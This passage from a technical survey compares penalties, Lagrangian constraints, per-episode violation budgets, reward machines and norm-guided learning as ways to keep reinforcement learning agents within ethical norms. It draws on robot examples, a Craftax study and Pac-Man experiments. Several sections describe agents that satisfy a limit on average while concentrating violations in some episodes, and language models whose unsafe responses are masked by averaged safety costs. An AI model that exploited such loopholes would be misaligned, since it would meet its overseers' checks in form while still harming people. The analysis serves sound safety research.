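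| Exemplars | Cautious, and avoiding motorways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The second and sixth rows are identical, so two very different ethical theories can lead to the same behaviour. The cautious exemplars drive at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic, which is also the fastest driving that the longer list of forbidden states permits.

The last row is harder to explain. The paper defines an action as acceptable if any exemplar took it, so adding exemplars can only widen the choice of actions and can't raise the price. The simulation must have used a stricter rule, perhaps requiring the car to be cautious and avoid motorways and crowded places at the same time.

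### The user study

Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether engineers found constraints easier to use than rewards. They recruited seven experts in planning and robotics who had experience with MDPs but not with ethics. Each expert had to make the car obey two rules on journeys to an office from any starting point. The car must never drive at high speed in heavy traffic, and it could drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per journey on average. Each expert did this twice, in random order, once by modifying the reward function and once by specifying duties, penalties and a tolerance.

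With the duties, every expert produced a policy that was optimal for the task and committed exactly one of the limited violations. With the reward function, most experts produced policies that were either too aggressive, committing more than one violation to save time, or too conservative, committing less than one violation but making the journey slower. Development took an average of 24 minutes with the duties and 45 minutes with the reward function.

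This is direct evidence for the claim that rewards are hard to adjust by hand, though it comes from seven people using the researchers' own software. The choice of rule also favoured the constraint. An expert could enter "at most once on average" as a tolerance of 1, but had to use trial and error to find a reward that led to the same frequency. A plain ban on speeding would have been a fairer test of penalties, since any large penalty would have worked. The study also does not show how the experts would have done with an algorithm that calculates the weight, such as the one Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published the same year.

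### The penalty weight inside a constraint

A constrained MDP maximises return subject to a limit on some expected cost, such as the number of violations. The duties principle is an example. Solvers often handle the limit by turning it into a penalty. If $V_0(\pi)$ is the task return, $N(\pi)$ the expected number of violations and $d$ the limit, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_0(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(N(\pi) - d\big)$$

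The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian is equivalent to maximising a reward with penalty weight $\lambda$. In the constrained problem, however, the designer chooses $d$ and the solver finds $\lambda$.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) explain in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that constrained MDPs have no duality gap, which means there is a multiplier at which the highest value of the Lagrangian equals the highest task return possible within the limit. Even a penalty weighted by this multiplier can't always replace the constraint, because other policies may reach the same value of the Lagrangian while breaking the limit.

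The medicine robot shows how this happens. The example is not from any of these papers. Suppose the robot may take medicine without paying on at most 25% of its trips. The best policy uses the whole allowance. It steals with probability 0.25 and queues otherwise, so its expected return is 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 8 = 10. No fixed penalty singles out this policy:

| Penalty for theft | Optimal behaviour | Share of trips with a theft | Task return |
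|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Always steal | 100% | 16 |
| Exactly 8 | Any mixture | 0% to 100% | 8 to 16 |
| Above 8 | Always queue | 0% | 8 |

The multiplier is 8, and at that weight the Lagrangian is 10 for every mixture of stealing and queuing. Always stealing therefore maximises it just as well as stealing on a quarter of trips. The designer can still use the multiplier to see how much the limit reduces the return, since each extra percentage point of permitted theft adds 0.08.

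Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove the general point with an agent that moves between three places. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of two places and as much time as possible at the third. The agent can achieve this by choosing at random between the two moves available in each place. With fixed weights on the three places, it either stays in one place or neglects part of its task, unless the weights are all equal, in which case every policy is optimal.

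They solve this by letting the multiplier keep changing while the agent works, and including it in the agent's state. After each period, the agent raises the multiplier if it has exceeded the limit and lowers it if it has not. Suppose a theft raises the medicine robot's penalty by 0.75 and an honest trip lowers it by 0.25, starting from 7.9. The robot steals, which raises the penalty to 8.65. It then queues three times as the penalty falls to 8.40, 8.15 and 7.90, and steals again on the fifth trip. It steals on one trip in four, although the policy it follows at any moment is either to always steal or to always queue. If the designer stopped adjusting the multiplier and kept the current policy permanently, the robot would break the limit or earn less than it could.

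The multiplier records past violations. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, if some policy stays strictly within every limit, the agent's long-run averages satisfy the limits with probability 1, and its task reward comes close to the best possible. The guarantee covers only those averages, so a single episode can still exceed a limit. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, for example, a Lagrangian agent with a budget of one violation exceeded it in its worst episodes.

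*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives each state its own changing multiplier, which stays finite where the agent can satisfy the constraint and grows without limit where it can't. The researchers therefore suggest capping the multiplier at a large value. Where the agent can't satisfy the constraint, it in effect ignores its task and concentrates on the constraint, much as it would with a very large fixed penalty.

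### Principles that consider other people

The three principles describe the agent's duties without modelling anyone else. Utilitarianism and similar theories need to know how an action affects others. Nashed and colleagues therefore add a moral community, the set of agents whose interests count, and give the planner a model of each member's possible states and their values. They propose three more principles, each with a tolerance $\tau$:

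- **Golden Rule:** no action may lower any member's expected value by more than $\tau$.
- **Act utilitarianism:** every action must bring the members' total expected value to within $\tau$ of the highest possible total.
- **Veil of ignorance:** the agent's value may differ by at most $\tau$ from that of any member in the same situation, ignoring certain personal circumstances, such as who has right of way.

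They tested these on cars merging from two lanes into one. A car with right of way can let another car in or keep going, and loses 1 for every time step until it has merged. Without ethics, it always keeps going. The table shows the deterministic policies that resulted from different tolerances.

| Principle | No policy exists | Always lets others in | Sometimes does | Never does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
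| Act utilitarianism | – | below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 and above |
| Golden Rule | – | – | below 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, with added accident risk | below 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 and above |
| Veil of ignorance, ignoring lane | below 1.69 | – | – | 1.69 and above |

Act utilitarianism always has a solution, because some action always gives the highest total. The Golden Rule can protect individuals better, because under it a large benefit to one driver can't make up for a loss to another.

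The results also weaken the first objection to penalties. With the added accident risk, a tolerance of 0.49 leaves the car with no permissible policy, while a tolerance of 0.50 lets it behave as if it had no ethics. This change is as abrupt as the medicine robot's switch at a penalty of 8. Nashed and colleagues consider constraints better than changes to the reward, but acknowledge that it is still hard to predict which policy a moral principle will produce.

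A constraint is only as reliable as the model behind it. When Nashed and colleagues replaced the model of how the car's actions affect others with uniform guesses, the car never let anyone in under the Golden Rule or act utilitarianism, whatever the tolerance. Driving on satisfied both principles because the model no longer predicted that it would hurt anyone. Better models take more work and more computing time, although the planner needed less than a second for a problem with about 100 states and four other drivers.

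### Constraints written in logic

A designer can also write the constraint as a formula instead of a limit on a sum. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) use deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. A typical rule is that the agent ought to ensure at least a 0.85 probability of reaching its goal without first entering a hazard. They suggest that engineers can take such probabilities from studies of how often a system's components fail.

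Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the rule and improves it one state at a time:

1. Calculate the probability of satisfying the rule from each state under the current policy.
2. For each action in the chosen state, calculate that probability if the agent takes the action once and then follows the current policy.
3. Discard the actions for which the probability is too low.
4. Switch to the best remaining action if it increases the task value.

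Makarova and Abbas prove that this process ends at a policy that satisfies the rule and cannot be improved by any permitted change in a single state. But a better policy may require changes in several states at once. In a test with only six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, when the best policy had a value of 78.71. Random exploration sometimes helped. With the best setting, the algorithm found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs for the rule about avoiding a hazard.

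The proof also doesn't seem to cover one case. Suppose a robot earns reward for every step it spends on its charger, but ought to fetch medicine eventually with probability at least 0.9. Waiting one more step doesn't lower that probability as long as the robot leaves afterwards, so waiting passes the check in step 3. If the algorithm then makes waiting the robot's policy, the robot waits at every step and never leaves. A designer can prevent this by rechecking the whole policy after each change.

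The algorithm considers only policies that choose one fixed action in each state. If the medicine robot must avoid theft with probability at least 0.75, it therefore queues on every trip and gets a return of 8. The policy that mixes queuing and stealing gets a return of 10 and also satisfies the rule, but many owners would prefer a robot that never steals.

### Choosing between them

If the agent can always obey a ban, a large enough penalty and a constraint lead to the same behaviour, so the choice is mostly practical. A penalty works with any ordinary learning algorithm, and the learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, whereas the linear program requires them. When the task changes often, a constraint such as "no theft" is easier to maintain because it stays the same, while a penalty may need recalculating.

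A constraint is the better choice when the rule contains a number. For example, the owner may accept a one-in-500 risk of knocking over another customer. The designer can enter that limit directly. A robot that faces a one-in-a-thousand risk when it queues is within the limit, so it still runs its errand. With a penalty, the robot would run the errand only if the designer knew to set the penalty below 8,000.

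But an agent under a constraint has no reason to do better than the limit. The policies in the user study committed exactly one violation because the rule permitted one, and the medicine robot would take any risk within its limit that saved it a step. A penalty discourages every violation, so it suits harms that the agent should keep as low as is reasonable. A designer can use both, setting a constraint at the most violations the owner will tolerate and a modest penalty for each violation within that limit.

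A penalty is also preferable when norms conflict and the agent has to act, because the agent can still choose the lesser violation. Both methods need a separate definition of what counts as a violation. Vishwanath and colleagues argue that researchers should now accept that constraints and multiple objectives can produce much ethical behaviour, and should concentrate on how to represent ethics in them.

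## Can an agent comply on average and still have harmful episodes?

A penalty for each violation and a limit on expected violations both depend only on the average number of violations. Suppose one medicine robot knocks into one customer on each of ten trips, while another makes nine clean trips and knocks into ten customers on the tenth. Both average one violation per trip, so both satisfy a limit of one expected violation per trip. With a penalty of 12 per violation, each is penalised 120 in total.

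Changing the penalty weight $\lambda$ doesn't distinguish the two robots. If $N$ is the number of violations in an episode (one complete run of the task), the expected penalty is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[N]$, and both robots have the same $\mathbb{E}[N]$. To distinguish them, the objective has to apply a function to each episode's total before averaging, and that function can't be proportional to the total.

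### Averaging before or after scoring

Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the list of an episode's returns, one for each objective, and let $u$ be a utility function that turns such a list into a single number. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, distinguish two ways to score a policy:

$$\text{utility of the average} = u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]), \qquad \text{average utility} = \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

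Scalarised expected returns (SER) are $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$, and expected scalarised returns (ESR) are $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$. They are equal if $u$ is a weighted sum, because $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{G}] = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]$. A penalised reward is a weighted sum, so it makes no difference whether the designer averages before or after applying $u$.

For other utilities, applying $u$ before or after averaging can reverse the ranking of policies. In a simplified version of Roijers and colleagues' example, $u$ multiplies the two returns. One action gives returns of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and another always gives (1, 1). The first action's average returns are (1.5, 1.5), which have a utility of 2.25, compared with 1 for the second action. But every episode with the first action has a utility of 0, so the second action has the higher average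 utility.

Roijers and colleagues recommend measuring the utility of the average return when one user runs the policy many times and the returns accumulate. If each episode serves a different person, they recommend measuring the utility of each episode's return and then averaging. A treatment policy might give one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next patient neither. The average relief and side effects could look excellent, but each patient has only one course of treatment. At the time of their survey, Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on multi-objective MDPs that used the average utility.

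*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes another option, which applies the utility to the rewards at every step. This can't express a rule such as "at most one violation per trip", because the rewards at a single step don't show how many violations came before.

### What a sweep of penalty weights can find

Designers often train one agent for each of several penalty weights and choose among the results. This method can find only policies on the convex hull, so it misses compromises that are not optimal under any weight. Suppose a mining company can extract 10 tonnes of one mineral at one site, 10 tonnes of another at a second site, or 4 tonnes of each at a third. The third site is not optimal under any pair of weights, even if the company wants both minerals. Roijers and colleagues use a similar example without these numbers.

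If only averages matter, the company loses nothing. Choosing between the first two sites with equal probability gives it an average of 5 tonnes of each mineral, which is better than the third site offers. Roijers and colleagues explain that random mixtures of policies on the hull can always match or beat the averages of a policy that the sweep misses. But each trip still yields only one mineral, so a mixture can make up for the missing policy on average without any single episode resembling it.

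### Three dilemmas in a survival game

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley tested whether the choice of objective matters in practice in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, a preprint from August 2026. Their agents played Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. They defined three dilemmas:

- **No Killing:** killing a passive creature, such as a cow, is a violation. The agent can grow plants for food instead.
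- **Sustainability:** every unit of wood beyond the first 8 in an episode is a violation.
- **Proportional Force:** killing a hostile creature that was more than 5 tiles away is a violation.

Each violation carried a penalty of 10, kept separate from the game's own reward. They compared four training methods:

- **Penalties with termination** added the penalty to the game reward. One version ended the episode at the first violation, another ended it at the fourth, and another never ended it.
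- **Weighted penalties** multiplied the penalty by a weight between 0.1 and 10.
- **A Lagrangian constraint** capped average violations at a number between 0.5 and 4 per episode.
- **A per-episode utility** scored each episode's totals before averaging.

The study comprised 183 training runs, including variants and controls, with three random seeds for each setting. All the agents used the same network and learning algorithm. The researchers then tested every agent without penalties or early termination and counted each violation. The game's achievement flags record only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so relying on them would have hidden the worst episodes.

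### A utility with a violation budget

If an episode has task return $R$ and $v$ violations, the per-episode utility with a budget of $k$ violations is

$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - c\,v, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The factor in front of $R$ is close to 1 while the agent is within its budget and close to 0 once the agent exceeds it. The agent then loses nearly all its task return, including what it earned before the last violation. Each violation also carries a penalty of $c$, which Singh and colleagues set at 1 for budgets of one or more and at 10 for a budget of zero.

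The next table applies these formulas to agents that break the rule as the two medicine robots do. The calculations are not from the paper, and they assume a task return of 34 in every episode.

| Objective | One violation in each of ten episodes | Ten violations in one episode, none in nine |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 per violation | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| One-violation budget, applied to the average | 32.9 | 32.9 |
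| One-violation budget, applied to each episode | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Zero budget, applied to each episode | −9.9 | 20.5 |

Only the last two objectives distinguish the patterns, and they rank the patterns in opposite orders. The agent does better to spread its violations out if the budget is one, but to concentrate them if the budget is zero, since concentrating them makes one episode exceed the budget instead of ten. A per-episode objective therefore doesn't always discourage very bad episodes, and a zero budget may encourage them if the agent can't avoid violations altogether.

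An agent that has exceeded its budget also has little reason to continue its task. If a medicine robot with a budget of one accidentally bumped into two customers, it would get almost no credit for delivering the medicine, however urgently the patient needed it.

### Why the agent must see its running total

Under a budget of one, the first kill carries a penalty of about 1 and the second about 35, so the right action depends on whether the agent has already killed something. Singh and colleagues therefore added the episode's running totals of reward and penalty to what the agent observes. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove that an agent that ignores its past penalties can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy within a strict budget, even with one state, two actions and two steps. Such an agent must either be too cautious or risk exceeding the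 budget.

The agent also needs a reward at each step, although the utility applies to the whole episode. Singh and colleagues set each step's reward to the change in the utility of the running totals. These rewards add up exactly to the episode's utility only without discounting. The main runs in their study used a discount factor of 0.99, which they found could bias returns by up to 3 or 4 points. The method resembles potential-based shaping, but it can change the optimal policy because the final state's potential is the episode's score instead of 0.

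### Similar averages, different episodes

Without any penalty, agents had a mean return of about 37, killed a passive creature in 95% of No Killing episodes and took about 5 units too much wood in Sustainability episodes. When the methods reduced kills almost to zero, mean returns fell to between 30.9 and 31.9, or about 84% of the return without a penalty.

The methods also had the same frontier when Singh and colleagues plotted mean return against mean violations. The researchers had expected this, because weighted penalties can already achieve the best averages. If a per-episode objective did better than weighted penalties on this graph, that would suggest the agents trained with them were badly tuned.

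The methods differed in how their violations were spread across episodes. The table shows the No Killing agents that Singh and colleagues compared at similar returns, with about 2,400 test episodes for each. The last column gives the average number of kills in the worst tenth of episodes.

| Agent | Mean return | Episodes with more than one kill | Kills in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
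| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted penalty, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The comparison is not entirely fair to the agent with the weighted penalty. Singh and colleagues consider it generous to that agent because its return is higher, but the agent also killed nearly twice as often per step as the per-episode agent, so it would probably have had more bad episodes under any objective. Its weight of 0.1 also reduced the penalty from 10 to 1, which is less than the return of about 2.5 that they estimate a kill was worth.

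The Lagrangian agent is a better comparison because its return and rate of killing were both close to the per-episode agent's. It went over budget in roughly 31 episodes, against 10 for the per-episode agent, which is a small but real difference. The per-episode agent still killed a creature in about half its episodes, because its budget allowed it to.

The gap was much larger in Sustainability. At returns of about 34.5, the per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent did so in 55%. In their worst tenth of episodes, they averaged 1.14 and 3.73 violations respectively. However, one training run collapsed. The penalty for a violation within the budget was also almost as large as the value of the extra wood, so the agent had little reason to use the budget.

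The researchers also gave the running total to agents trained with weighted penalties, to test whether it caused the improvement by itself. On No Killing, one such agent averaged 1.12 kills in its worst tenth of episodes at a return of 32.5, close to the 1.18 of an ordinary weighted-penalty agent at 32.9. This suggests that the objective mattered more than the running total, though a comparison at the per-episode agent's return of 34.2 would have been more direct.

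Larger budgets didn't help the agent on No Killing. As the budget rose from 1 to 2 to 4, mean return went from 34.15 to 34.00 to 33.24, while kills in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 to 2.10.

### A utility learned from labelled episodes

Singh and colleagues also trained a small neural network to learn the utility from examples. They paired episodes from already trained agents and used their own rule, rather than human judges, to label the better episode in each pair. The network learned to give that episode a higher score. The experiment therefore tested whether a network could copy a stated rule from examples.

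On No Killing, agents trained with the learned utility performed about as well as those trained with the strict written one, with returns of 31.1 and 30.9. The No Killing examples included episodes with up to 11 violations, but the worst Proportional Force example contained only one. At a task return of 40 on Proportional Force, the network then scored an episode with three violations at −21.9 and an episode with one violation at −26.2, so it ranked the worse episode higher.

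The network had learned that a violation was bad, but none of its examples showed that more violations were worse. A designer who learns a utility from past cases therefore needs to include cases with several violations or build in the rule that an extra violation never improves an episode.

### Limits of the experiment

The Proportional Force rule is a weak test of the training methods, because even the unconstrained agent made a forbidden kill only about once in 70,000 steps. The detector also judged force by distance alone, so killing a distant archer counted as a violation even if the archer was shooting at the agent.

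All the results come from one game and detectors the researchers wrote by hand, with only three training runs per setting. No independent team seems to have repeated the study. Singh and colleagues left for future work a comparison with hard-budget methods, which aim to keep every episode within a limit.

### Hard budgets

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) add the remaining harm budget to the agent's state. Each unit of harm reduces the budget, and once it falls below zero, the agent receives a large fixed penalty at every step. They prove that if this penalty is infinite and some policy has a finite expected return, the optimal policy stays within the budget with probability 1.

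Their experiments on very different tasks support the main finding from Craftax. On a simulated pendulum, agents with Lagrangian constraints exceeded the limit in some episodes, while agents with the budget in their state stayed within it in every test. On a double pendulum, agents with average constraints prioritised the task from some starting positions and safety from others. In a harder navigation task, the budget-aware agents exceeded the limit in a few episodes.

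Sootla and colleagues also hid the budget from the agent. On the double pendulum, the agent became too cautious and left much of its budget unused, as McMahan and Zhu's result would suggest. Raising the fixed penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of bad episodes, but some returned at 10,000 and above, probably because such large numbers disrupted training.

Strict budgets are also harder to plan for. McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The problem includes, as a special case, the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. If the costs are suitably bounded, the planner can efficiently find a policy that may exceed the budget by up to a small chosen amount. Unlike a limit on average violations, a strict budget never requires a random choice between good and bad conduct.

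*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) calculates the smallest remaining budget at which each action is safe. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the state for agents that learn from existing records. A designer can also limit the probability of a harmful episode, for example to 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that limiting this probability is not equivalent to limiting the expected cost, although a suitable expected-cost limit can guarantee that the probability stays within its limit.

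### Safe answers that hide unsafe ones

The same problem arises when developers train language models to be both helpful and safe. Peng, Guo and colleagues call it "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). A separate model gives unsafe responses a positive score and safe ones a negative score. Two responses with scores of −10 and 5 average −2.5, so they satisfy a limit of 0 even though one is unsafe. This is worse than averaging violation counts, because an extremely safe response can offset an unsafe one.

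Peng and colleagues replace each negative cost with 0 before averaging. The average can then be zero only if every response is safe. They started one experiment with a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer, but training with their method reduced the number of unsafe responses.

In their main comparison, they trained the language model Alpaca-7B with each method. The cost model judged 96.1% of responses safe with their method and 90.6% with a Lagrangian method that limited the average cost. When GPT-4 judged the responses instead, the shares fell to 72.0% and 51.2%.

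*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) deliberately limits only the average cost. It argues that constraining every possible response would make training brittle, because the worst response would dominate. Peng and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem by averaging the costs of unsafe responses instead of using only the worst one.

### When is it fair to average violations?

Averaging over episodes is appropriate when only the long-run total matters. Singh and colleagues give the example of a limit on power use, where a robot that uses too much electricity today can use less tomorrow. But they argue that good conduct in one episode does not undo ethical harm in another.

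This is true, but it doesn't show that harm is worse when it is concentrated in one episode. Ten cows die whether the agent kills them in one episode or over ten. An agent limited to one kill per episode can still kill a thousand cows in a thousand episodes. Someone who cares about the cows may reasonably want to minimise the total, and the average measures that.

A per-episode limit is easier to justify when each further violation does more damage than the last. For example, taking ten trees from one small wood may destroy it, while all ten woods would survive if each lost one tree. The limit also makes sense when each episode affects a different person, as in medical treatment, and no one person should bear most of the harm.

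The designer must then define an episode in a way that matches the harm. If the medicine robot may bump into one customer per trip, it could bump into the same frail customer on every trip and stay within its limit. To protect that customer, the designer would have to set a limit for each person and carry the count over from one trip to the next.

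## Which norms cannot be written as a penalty on a single action?

Many ordinary norms, such as the limit per customer, depend on the past. For example, a robot that leaves a trolley in the hall of the robot's owner overnight may be breaking the rule "return what you borrow", but only if the trolley belongs to somebody else. A penalty on a state and an action can enforce such a norm only if the state includes the relevant part of the past.

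### One bit of memory

Suppose the medicine robot can borrow a neighbour's trolley for a heavy order, which saves it 5 steps. Returning the trolley in the evening takes 3 steps. On other days the robot uses an identical trolley that belongs to its owner. If the state contains only the time and the positions of the robot and the trolley, it doesn't record whose trolley the robot has in the evening.

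The designer could penalise leaving a trolley in the hall overnight. If the penalty is below 3, the robot keeps the neighbour's trolley, and if it is above 3, the robot gives the owner's trolley to the neighbour. A penalty on borrowing doesn't help, because by evening the robot has already incurred it, whatever it does next.

Adding one variable to the state solves the problem. Let $m$ be 1 while a loan is outstanding and 0 otherwise. The robot then receives a penalty of 12 if the day ends with $m = 1$.

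| Evening | Take the trolley to the neighbour | Leave it in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's trolley ($m = 0$) | −3 | 0 |
| Neighbour's trolley ($m = 1$) | −3 | −12 |

The robot now makes the right choice on both evenings. The Bellman equation also includes the later loss from returning the trolley in the value of borrowing it that morning, which is 5 − 3 = 2. If the trolley saved only 2 steps, the robot wouldn't borrow it.

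The rule also needs a deadline. Waiting one more evening never breaks the rule "return it some day", so there is no point at which to apply the penalty. If returning the trolley has a reward of −3 and the discount factor is 0.9 per day, returning it tomorrow is worth −2.7 today, so every evening the robot prefers to wait. A penalty of more than 0.3 for each day the loan is outstanding would make the robot return the trolley at once.

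Adding memory makes the planning problem larger. A deadline of a week requires a count of the days left. If each of ten objects may or may not be on loan, there are 1,024 combinations, and the planner has to consider all of them in every ordinary state.

### Tracking a norm with an automaton

The variable $m$ and the rules for updating it form a small automaton, a machine that moves between a few internal states when certain events occur. A reward machine is an automaton that also gives the agent a reward at each move. This one enforces the loan rule:

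| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | Robot borrows the trolley | On loan | 0 |
| On loan | Robot returns the trolley | No loan | 0 |
| On loan | Day ends | Overdue | −12 |
| Overdue | Robot returns the trolley | No loan | 0 |

Each pair of an ordinary state and a machine state becomes one state of a larger MDP. The reward in this MDP depends only on the current state and action, so planners and Q-learning work as before.

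A restraining bolt, named after the device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, uses the same idea but keeps the norm separate from the agent's design. The bolt has its own sensors and automata, and it gives the agent the current state of the automata and extra rewards for complying with the norm. A robot whose own sensors don't register who owns a trolley can still learn to return it if the bolt signals that a loan is outstanding.

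Designers can write the rule in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", and have software translate it into the automaton. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes several systems that do this and base the agent's reward on the automaton's states. Neufeld considers this logic well suited to simple safety constraints but less so to legal and ethical norms, which have exceptions, permissions and special definitions.

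### Why demonstrations may hide the rule

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz objected in 2017 that inverse reinforcement learning can't infer norms with a complex structure in time. For example, suppose that on 60 of 100 recorded evenings a person returned a trolley they had borrowed, and on the other 40 a person kept a trolley they owned. If the learner's data omit the loans, all 100 evenings appear as the same state, in which people return the trolley 60% of the time. With a rationality parameter of 1, the best-fitting penalty for keeping a trolley is 3 + ln(60/40), or about 3.4. An agent that maximises reward under this penalty gives away even the trolleys it owns.

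The queue of recent records that Wu and Lin proposed in reply doesn't solve this, because even the newest records would mix borrowers with owners.

If the records include the loan, the same 100 evenings fit the rule perfectly. The difficulty is knowing which past events to record. Alcaraz reports that Arnold and colleagues proposed a hybrid method that represents norms explicitly. Alcaraz also discusses a method by Scheutz and Little that extracts obligations from observed behaviour, but objects that this method can't distinguish norms from conveniences. People who take an item from a shop shelf go on to pay for it, and people going to the tenth floor take the lift, but only paying is an obligation.

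### What a Markov reward cannot express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. The rankings can leave some pairs uncompared. They proved that, in some environments, there are tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can express.

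One of their counterexamples has two states with two actions each, which makes four policies, only one of them unacceptable. The norm "take at most one free sample" has this structure. Suppose a robot always passes two counters and can take a sample at each. Let $x$ be the extra reward for taking a sample at the first counter and $y$ the extra reward at the second, after any discounting.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Extra return |
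|---|---|---|
| Take neither | Yes | 0 |
| Take only the first | Yes | $x$ |
| Take only the second | Yes | $y$ |
| Take both | No | $x + y$ |

For all three acceptable policies to be optimal, their returns must be equal, so $x$ and $y$ must both be 0. But then the unacceptable policy, taking both actions, also returns 0 and is optimal too.

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. Setting $x$ and $y$ to −1 meets this requirement, since taking both samples returns −2. However, an agent that maximises this reward never takes a sample, although the rule allows it to take one.

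Some norms fail even the looser test. Suppose the robot passes two customers and must treat them alike, by helping both or neither. Let $y$ now be the extra reward for helping the second. Helping neither must be better than helping only the second, so $y$ must be negative. But helping both must be better than helping only the first, which requires $y$ to be positive, so no reward can satisfy both conditions.

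Adding one bit of memory to the state makes it possible to penalise the violation in both examples. If the state records whether the robot took the first sample, the designer can penalise taking a second, much as a per-episode budget does. If it records whether the robot helped the first customer, the designer can penalise treating the second customer differently. Abel and colleagues' theorem still holds because it concerns a fixed set of states, and adding memory changes that set.

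"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also provides algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A designer could use them to check whether the state needs to include more history. But the designer would first have to specify which policies are acceptable, and a problem with ten states and two actions in each already has 1,024 deterministic policies.

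*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markovian reward to express tasks with several objectives, tasks that are sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. "Never go where you couldn't turn back" is a modal norm. Recording the past doesn't help express it, because it concerns the routes open to the agent.

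### Norms that apply after a violation

Some norms apply only after the agent has broken another. A driver must not hit anyone, but a driver who does must stop and help. Philosophers call the second rule a contrary-to-duty obligation.

Penalising only the collision doesn't make the agent help afterwards. Suppose the medicine robot loses 12 for knocking a customer over, and helping the customer up takes 5 steps that lose 1 each. After the collision the robot has lost the 12 whatever it does, so its return is 5 higher if it leaves. The robot will help only if the state records the collision and leaving without helping carries a second penalty of more than 5.

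Rewarding the robot for helping would be riskier than penalising it for leaving, because any reward above 12 + 5 = 17 would let it increase its return by knocking customers over and helping them up. With the penalty for leaving, every collision still lowers its return. The Ethical MDP's small penalty for repaired harm serves a similar purpose.

Norms can also conflict. Neufeld gives the example of a parent who must not speed but ought to if a child is dying in the car. Ranking one rule above the other determines what the parent should do, but not whether speeding should still be penalised. A penalty seems pointless if the emergency was beyond the parent's control. But if a robot has promised to be in two places at once, penalising it for breaking one promise gives it a reason not to make both.

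### Norm-guided reinforcement learning

Neufeld's method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, leaves these judgements to a logical reasoner. The designer writes down obligations, prohibitions and permissions, along with rules for when one action counts as another. For example, drivers must not proceed at a red light, turning right counts as proceeding, and drivers may turn right if it is safe. The reasoner must infer that the permission overrides the prohibition.

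At each step of training, the method works as follows:

1. A labelling function turns the current state into facts, such as "the light is red".
2. Software combines the facts with the norms, in a logic that allows exceptions.
3. A theorem prover checks whether the norms prohibit the agent's action.
4. If they do, the agent receives a penalty of −1. Otherwise the penalty is 0.
5. The agent updates two Q-functions, one for the task reward and one for the penalties.

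The second Q-function lets the agent anticipate violations several steps ahead. To combine the two values, Neufeld tried both a weighted sum, as in the embedding theorem, and a lexicographic order with compliance first.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are ethical, because doubling it doubles every policy's expected total penalty without changing their order. The designer therefore doesn't need to tune the penalty's size, but the weighted version still needs a large enough weight.

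The main experiment used a Pac-Man game on a 5 by 3 grid with one ghost. Noothigattu and colleagues had used demonstrations to teach Pac-Man not to eat ghosts, but Neufeld derived the ban from three norms: Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Neufeld trained each agent for 9,000 games and tested it on 1,000. In some tests, a supervisor also applied the same norms during play and blocked prohibited actions.

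| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only, with supervisor | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Norm-guided, with supervisor | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

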